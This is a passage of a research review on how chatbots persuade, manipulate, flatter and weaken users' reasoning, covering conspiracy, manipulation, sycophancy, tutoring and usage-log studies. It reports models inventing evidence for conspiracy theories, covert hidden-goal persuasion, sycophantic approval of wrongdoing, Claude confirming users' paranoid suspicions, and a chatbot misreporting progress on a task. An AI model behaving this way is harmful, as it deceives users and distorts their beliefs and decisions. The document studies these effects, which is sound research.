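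The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to the facts, and most of their claims were accurate. However, in all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, a difference no one had asked for either.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a better test of cognitive hazard than policies or candidates, because most of them are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which a total of 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

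One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence for this, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. Most people's beliefs changed much less. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by an average of 13.6 points when it promoted a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The ordinary version, used in the second experiment, promoted the theories just as readily and had similar effects. Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour.

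In the third experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The average increase in belief fell to 4.6 points, while arguing against the theories worked about as well as before. The increase was smaller partly because in 15% of conversations the chatbot did not promote the theory as instructed. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate information, and belief in these conversations fell by 14 points. Even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the ordinary version.

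The instruction did not remove the effect completely. GPT-4o could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, like the simulated chatbot that reported only real headlines about vaccines. Fact-checkers would struggle to catch this because each claim might be accurate.

The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all explicitly permitted to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points, because it usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Only 4% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. This shows that a capable model can resist this kind of misuse, but the developers of the other three had not made theirs resist it.

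After the chatbot had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and had it rebut its false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who worried about aircraft ended up at 10%. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes and from a source that admitted the deception, and someone misled by a propagandist will rarely get a prompt correction or an admission.

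People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theories reduced the share who would post in favour of them by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theories increased it by less than 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. This caution may limit how far such beliefs spread, but researchers who look only at public posts could miss them.

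It is less clear whether people think worse of a chatbot that misleads them. In the first two experiments, participants thought the chatbot promoting the theory had made stronger arguments and given them more new information than the one arguing against it. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the chatbot had followed its instructions, participants gave better ratings to the chatbot arguing against the theory.

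### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

These experiments measured changes in belief, regardless of the methods the chatbots used. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study of its model Gemini 3 Pro, measured methods and results separately. Its measure of methods, propensity, is the share of the model's replies that contain a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. Its measure of results, efficacy, is how much more often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model than after reading one-sided information cards.

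The study had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or dietary supplements. In the investment task, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus payment on their decision. The researchers gave some copies of the model a hidden goal of pushing one option and told them to use manipulative cues. Other copies had the same goal but were told not to deceive anyone and could otherwise choose their own methods.

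In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the researchers had asked for them and 8.8% when they had not, but the model changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally often in both cases. In the other two tasks, the manipulative instructions helped on some measures but not others. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, perhaps because people resented them, while attempts to make the participant distrust other people were correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, since the model chose when to use each cue.

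A developer that tested only for manipulative phrases could therefore miss a chatbot that is very good at changing minds. Neither measure is enough to establish harm, because efficacy includes the effects of honest argument. The 8.8% is also not an estimate of how often Gemini manipulates ordinary users, who do not normally talk to a model with a hidden goal.

Results from one setting did not carry over well to another. The model was most effective in the investment task and least effective in the health task, where participants found it repetitive. The cards in the health task were also unusually persuasive, which made the model look worse by comparison. On most measures, people in India responded differently from people in either of the other two countries, so experiments on British and American participants, which make up most of this research, may be a poor guide to how people elsewhere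 respond.

### Comparison with human experts

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviewed the field and found it unclear whether language models could persuade people better than other people could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since found that they can in typed conversations between strangers. The study compared AI models with several groups of people, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. The groups included the top tenth of more than 1,100 people in a persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

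| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 14 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. This may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Making the AI write slower, shorter replies made much more difference. It normally answered in less than a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead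 of about 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write, which requires no special insight into people. Quantity may also weaken the open vigilance that Mercier describes, because nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. Participants whose partner had made a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to think the partner had lied. However, canvassers normally work face to face, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than any of the strangers in this study.

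### Getting people to act

A change of opinion matters more if people act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with conversations about a neutral topic.

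The chatbot's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. Telling it to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. The Rwandan station RTLM may also have worked partly by getting people who already agreed with it to act. An experiment that measures only opinions would miss this effect.

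In the last of the experiments that compared AI with human experts, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. But donating a few pence and signing a petition are small sacrifices, and these results do not show that a chatbot could persuade people to make much larger ones.

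### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the election experiments. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Nobody had repeated the arguments in the meantime, as a campaign or a daily companion might.

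All these researchers also paid people to take part and chose the topic for them. Participants in the 2025 study could have stopped after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they averaged seven, so many were probably interested. But they had signed up for a study, whereas most people who open a chatbot want help with something like a recipe or an email.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it as they liked. After four weeks, they secretly told one group's chatbot to argue, whenever the subject could come up naturally, against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. The other participants kept the ordinary version,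 and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the participants had voted on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

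The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade, but this only partly explains its small effect. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The secret instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for those it reached, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter, typically 54 words compared with 212.

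Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. The effect was 0.10 among people whose conversations in the last day had included an opening to raise the subject, although these people may have differed from the others. The tenfold gap therefore exaggerates how much weaker a covert argument is just after someone reads it, but it is a fair measure of what the whole eight-week effort achieved.

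Even with this restrained effort, users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. If users notice bias, the chatbot may also lose influence, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully or raise politics more often, but the company would then be easier to catch.

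Sceptics had expected something like this result. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can change minds but thinks real influence may be harder to achieve. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. The lack of evidence is weak support by itself, because covert operations try to leave no trace and open uses are still new. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, October 2026) described American campaigns as still experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. The field experiment supports the sceptics more strongly because it measured an effect and found it to be small.

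It supports them only on the kind of influence it tested, in which a chatbot has to steer people towards a subject they seldom bring up. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. The man who suspected his neighbours of spying on him raised the subject himself, so his chatbot didn't have to steer him towards it. People whose job is to read an AI system's reports and decide whether to trust the system will also give it their full attention.

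## Experiments in which an AI only agrees, suggests or does the work

Most people open a chatbot with a subject already in mind, so its influence depends on how it responds. It may agree with them, suggest words as they write, or do the task for them. Researchers have tested each of these without telling the AI to change the user's mind. The results are therefore the most direct evidence on whether an AI can make people's beliefs or reasoning worse without aiming to.

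### Flattery after a quarrel

On one Reddit forum, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, showed 11 leading models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed what the writer had done in 51% of cases. When they took a clear position on plainly harmful or dishonest plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, they approved 47% of the time.

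To test how such answers affect people, the researchers had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some participants got a chatbot that sided with them about as readily as commercial models do, and others got one that disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. In two further experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a single reply.

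| Experiment | Participants | Difference in feeling "in the right" | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences are between people who got flattery and people who got disapproval. After the live conversations, those who got flattery also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Training a chatbot on such ratings would reward flattery.

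The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than flattery making them more sure.

The live experiment is the most realistic of the three, but it can't show that anyone's judgement got worse, because nobody knew who had been at fault in 800 private quarrels. The imagined quarrels could be compared with the majority view on a forum, and flattery moved participants away from that view. The majority can be mistaken about right and wrong, but the forum's users at least had no stake in the quarrels.

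Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain the effect. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

The chatbot had no view of its own to promote. If two housemates had each told it about the same argument, it would have agreed with both, and each might have become less willing to apologise. Their average opinion of who was at fault might hardly have changed. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths's model, flattery makes people more certain of different things.

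The 2025 version of the paper described only two of these experiments. The one added later tested whether it matters who people think wrote a reply. Participants who believed an AI had written it trusted it less and thought it was worse, but flattery affected them just as much. The label "from an AI" is a weak warning, though, because it doesn't mention that the chatbot might choose its messages to please people, which the users who resisted flattery in the vaccine simulation knew. Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, so a warning that corrected this impression might work better.

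Participants gave their ratings right after reading a reply or finishing a conversation. The study measured what they intended to do, so it doesn't show how many of them later made up with the other person.

### Suggestions that lean one way

An assistant that suggests the next few words has even less opportunity to argue, since the user isn't talking to it. In 2023 Jakesch and co-authors asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned the same way, as did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

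Williams-Ceci and co-authors later ran two similar experiments with 2,582 people, on issues such as the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the view favoured in the assistant's suggestions, and the information in those suggestions did not fully explain the change. Perhaps people infer what they think from what they have just written.

Most of these participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning them about possible bias did not reduce its effect, even though the warning was more specific than the words "from an AI". A writer who knows that some suggestions may be slanted still has to work out which ones, and each suggestion is only a few words long.

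In both studies the researchers deliberately biased the assistant, so the results show the effects of a bias but not how one might arise. Glickman and Sharot (2025) studied how a bias can grow without anyone intending it. Participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and they chose "sad" slightly too often. A model trained on their answers chose "sad" much more often than they had.

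Training that rewards a model for matching people's answers can turn a slight bias in those answers into a strong one. Suppose people call 53 of every 100 unclear sets sad. A model that can't tell the sets apart will match their answers 53 times if it always says "sad", but only about 50 times (0.53² + 0.47²) if it says "sad" at random 53% of the time.

New participants who worked alongside the biased model began to choose "sad" more often too. The change appeared even in their first answer on each set, which they gave before seeing the model's, so they had picked up its bias rather than simply deferring to it. They often did not realise how much it had influenced them. The drift appeared within a single session, which leaves open whether it would last.

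### Offloading and surrender

An AI can affect how people reason, as well as what they believe, by doing the reasoning for them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) distinguishes cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task but still judges the result, from cognitive surrender, in which the person adopts the AI's answer as their own without evaluating it. For example, a driver who lets an app choose the route is offloading if they ignore its directions down a closed road, but has surrendered if they follow them without question.

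Participants answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, whenever they liked. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way.

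People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about four times out of five. They were also more confident than people without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the answers it was set to give were wrong.

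Relying on the chatbot could be reasonable. If it is right with probability p, these figures imply that people who have it will get 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) percent of the questions right. This exceeds 45.8% whenever p is above about 0.36, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy a little, to about 51%. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better source can be sensible. The harm is that people no longer catch the individual errors and feel surer about them.

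The word "surrender" also implies more than the experiments measured. When someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted following that answer as surrender, and rejecting it and getting the question right as offloading. Across all their experiments, with 1,372 people, 73% of these cases counted as surrender and 20% as offloading. In the remaining 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong.

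This count is based only on people's answers, so someone who carefully checked the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. Some people would also have given the chatbot's wrong answer without seeing it, because it was always the tempting one and people without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong.

Another of the experiments tested whether people check a chatbot's answers more when they have a reason to. Some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. However, they still answered only 45.5% of questions correctly when the chatbot was faulty, compared with 64.2% when they had to answer without it. People rarely get both payment and instant correction outside a laboratory, and they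 may learn that a chatbot misled them much later or not at all.

Access to an AI may also keep people from seeing the limits of what they know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who get AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy.

### Taking the AI away

The chatbot was available throughout Shaw and Nave's experiments, so they show reliance on it but don't test whether people reason worse afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* by removing the AI without warning.

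In one experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

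The measured gap may have been too large because the researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone who could not do fractions would usually miss that cutoff when working alone but could meet it with the AI's help, so the AI group may have kept more weak participants.

A second experiment, with 667 people, used a short test that everyone took without help. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a further experiment on reading comprehension, people also did worse and gave up more often after losing the AI.

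Scores depended more on how people had used the AI than on whether they had it. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had done about equally well on the first test. But participants with the AI chose how to use it, and someone who only wanted to finish quickly might both ask for answers and make little effort later.

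It is also unclear whether anyone lost a skill during the session, which took about 15 minutes in total. The people who worked alone had just practised on about a dozen problems and seen the solution after each mistake. The people who copied answers had missed that practice, so they may have learned less rather than lost a skill. Pay did not depend on getting the answers right, so people had little reason to persevere once the help was gone.

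### Evidence from a decade of mathematics homework

In an experiment by Bastani and co-authors, published in 2025, about 1,000 high school students practised mathematics over a semester. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on an exam taken without it. A version designed to act as a tutor reduced this harm.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to see whether something similar has happened outside experiments. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds, with graph problems, which are much harder to hand to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and adjust it on the screen. If students had begun to use chatbots, they should have started to finish word problems faster while taking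 as long as before on graph problems.

Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. Time spent on word problems did not fall in supervised placement tests.

Some questions in the placement tests check whether students still know something they have learned. Rismanchian and colleagues used only questions that the platform assigned at random. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters. A fall of that size would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 70% to about 64%. In unsupervised tests, where students could still consult a chatbot, the odds rose by 85%.

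This is the best evidence so far of lasting harm, although nobody observed which students used a chatbot. Something else that made word problems harder than graph problems after 2022, such as weaker reading, could explain the decline in supervised tests, but not easily the rise in unsupervised scores. The size of the harm is much less certain, since the supervised results rest on only 6,698 answers and are consistent with a fall in the odds of 2% to 44%.

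### AI tutors

Until recently, there was little evidence on AI tutors. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found more than 800 papers on AI and schooling by October 2025, of which only 20 gave strong evidence about cause and effect. These papers suggested that students do better while they have the AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. Tools that guided students through the steps looked more promising than those that only gave answers.

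Larger trials have since had opposite results. In autumn 2025, a public university in the United States gave some classes a study assistant that was based on GPT-4o and drew on the course materials. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, assigned it at random among 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students. Within the same course, students in classes with the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those in classes without it. Their participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was also 0.90 standard deviations lower.

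A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, adds that the loss across all courses was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It also reports that about 74% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

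Offloading is unlikely to explain the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations, because few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole loss had come from that 15%, they would have lost about two standard deviations on average, enough to take a typical student almost to the bottom of the class. A few short conversations can't plausibly have that effect.

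So most of the effect, if it is real, must have reached students another way. Instructors who had the assistant might have taught differently or set fewer online activities. With only 30 instructors in the trial, the group with the assistant might also have included more instructors who marked strictly, just by chance. Bartanen adds that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer. The others left it in a mode that supplied answers directly. The trial is therefore weak evidence about either tutoring or the loss of skills.

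Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found the opposite. They let instructors design AI tools for 55 classes with 7,200 students, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The instructors built practice tutors, simulated clients for students to interview and coaches that replied with questions. Most required students to attempt a problem before they saw an answer. One instructor rewrote the chatbot's instructions several times because it kept giving too much away.

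The researchers chose at random which classes got their AI tools immediately and which waited a term. They measured learning only with exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. Students in the classes with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average student above about 63% of the class. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.06 and 0.59. Students' engagement and their ratings of the courses did not measurably change.

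Some of the gain may have come from the instructors' careful thought about their own courses and the researchers' technical help, rather than from the AI. The trial was also too small to show which designs worked. But it shows that students can use AI for a whole term and know more at the end, when they no longer have it.

Other trials point the same way or show no effect:

- Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations.
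- *StudentBench* (2026) found that students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones.
- Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee with Khanmigo, a tutor set up to coach pupils and not to give answers. According to Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, it added nothing to ordinary practice on the same website.

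In these trials, whether a tutor withheld or gave answers did not consistently predict whether it helped or harmed students. Khanmigo withheld answers and made no difference, since pupils seldom used it. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who first had to read the textbook by themselves. Age and subject may matter too. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the university trial that found lower grades with another study by the same researcher, in which a little AI-powered practice seemed to help struggling middle school pupils with mathematics.

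### Reliance and lasting loss

These results differ in whether people still had the AI when researchers tested them, and in how much time had passed. Grouping them together as evidence that AI "makes people stupid" hides those differences.

| Study | Could people use the AI in the test? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Yes | Reliance on the AI, including on its errors |
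| Liu, Christian and colleagues | No, but they had used it minutes earlier | A brief drop in performance, perhaps from missed practice |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | No, in supervised tests | Weaker lasting knowledge among students in general, probably because of AI |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Grades covered a whole term with access to it | Lower grades, but few students had used the AI |
| Li and colleagues | No, in exams that usually took place under supervision | A gain in what students could do alone |

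Even the results on lasting knowledge concern students, who may never have learned the material. Losing an existing skill is different, and matters more for people who supervise AI systems. The closest evidence is the clinical study of doctors who had worked with AI for some months. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of cases before they began using it and 22.4% afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues class that study as correlational, so another change in those months might explain the decline. A stronger study would randomly assign some experienced doctors to use AI, test both groups without it months later, and then measure how quickly any lost skill returned with practice.

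## Records of ordinary chatbot use and reported cases

Records of ordinary conversations can show roughly how often an AI changes what people believe or can do when they use chatbots as they please. Experiments can show that such changes happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude and holds the records. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the analysis on the same data, although the team published the instructions it gave its software.

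### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It could pressure her into putting the economy above wildlife, against her real values. Or she could be short of time and let the AI write a public comment that misstates her view.

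This definition leaves out most lost skills. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS does not count as disempowered. The study therefore can't show whether Claude's users are getting worse at thinking without it.

Researchers can seldom tell from a chat log what someone values, or whether their account of their life is true. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. A doctor has this potential because patients depend on the doctor for both treatment and an explanation of what is wrong, but a good doctor does them no harm. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only when the user gave some sign of it, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

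To protect privacy, the researchers had software read the conversations. One Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. The software then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group without identifying anyone.

On a test set, the stronger model came within one level of human raters' judgements more than 95% of the time. Agreement within one level is a loose standard for a four-level scale. Claude rated about five conversations as moderate on distorted beliefs for every one it rated as severe. At that ratio, a classifier that wrongly rated one in five moderate cases as severe would double the severe count, and the test would still count those ratings as agreement.

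### From a rate to a number of conversations

Severe cases were rare. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study and the number of cases they would imply among 100 million conversations, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative guess at how many a large chatbot has in a day.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate | Cases in 100 million |
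|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

The last column counts conversations rather than people, and someone in crisis may start several in a day. Its figures also depend on the assumption that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users.

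Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers found no signs of actual distortion in value judgements, but this doesn't reassure them, because people may not notice when their values shift. They think actual distortion is probably more common than they measured, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

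This is plausible for regretted actions but less certain for beliefs, because the classifier had only the user's side of the story. The possible false beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. If Claude told a user that her partner was a narcissist, neither the classifier nor the researchers could check whether that was true.

Risky conversations were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one measure, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship would probably have a higher overall rate than Claude.

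In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude more often agreed too readily than invented facts, which it seldom did. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These conversations typically lasted 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and users built further suspicions on each confirmation, much like the simulated users who spiralled about vaccines.

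Anthropic emphasises that Claude did not push people into this. Users asked "am I wrong?" or "write this for me", and Claude obliged. That description is fair, and it fits a hazard without a goal behind it. Anthropic still bears responsibility, because it has a great deal of influence over how Claude responds to such requests.

### The rise during 2025 and what users thought

Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential increased over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

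The cause of the increase is unknown. It came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have been more sudden. Personal subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the shift in subjects doesn't fully explain the increase. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude.

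The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 50 risky ones and 500 complaints about faulty code. If better models halve the number of complaints, the total falls to 750 and the risky share rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though the number of risky conversations is the same.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average on all three measures. This pattern appeared in every subject area, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more warmly than technical ones. Approval was below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

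These ratings show a weakness in training on feedback. Such training might teach a chatbot to avoid advice that people soon regret, but people can't give a lower rating for an error they haven't noticed.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict what raters will like, would reward such behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, sampled 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets of those answers. The share of disempowering answers among its picks changed little as the sets grew, so the preference model did little to worsen or correct the problem, at least on these artificial prompts.

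### Users who feel more capable

People who use chatbots every day often describe feeling empowered by them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Participants recorded video diaries about their use of AI, and the researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Google funded the study, and several of the researchers worked there.

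Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, meaning the ability to shape their own lives. One parent had learned enough about autism to question the clinicians supporting their son. A flight attendant had learned to make music and become a DJ.

Such gains mattered more to them than the chatbots' mistakes. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt that AI had helped her with more important things, such as recognising spiritual abuse and leaving a religious cult.

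Another participant, Angela, had lost a parent and become estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues' classifier might have rated the same conversations as showing dependence, or as handing moral judgements over to an AI. Her account and that rating could both be accurate, because good advice may have improved her life while leaving her less practised at making decisions alone. Neither her account nor a chat log can show how she would have managed without the advice.

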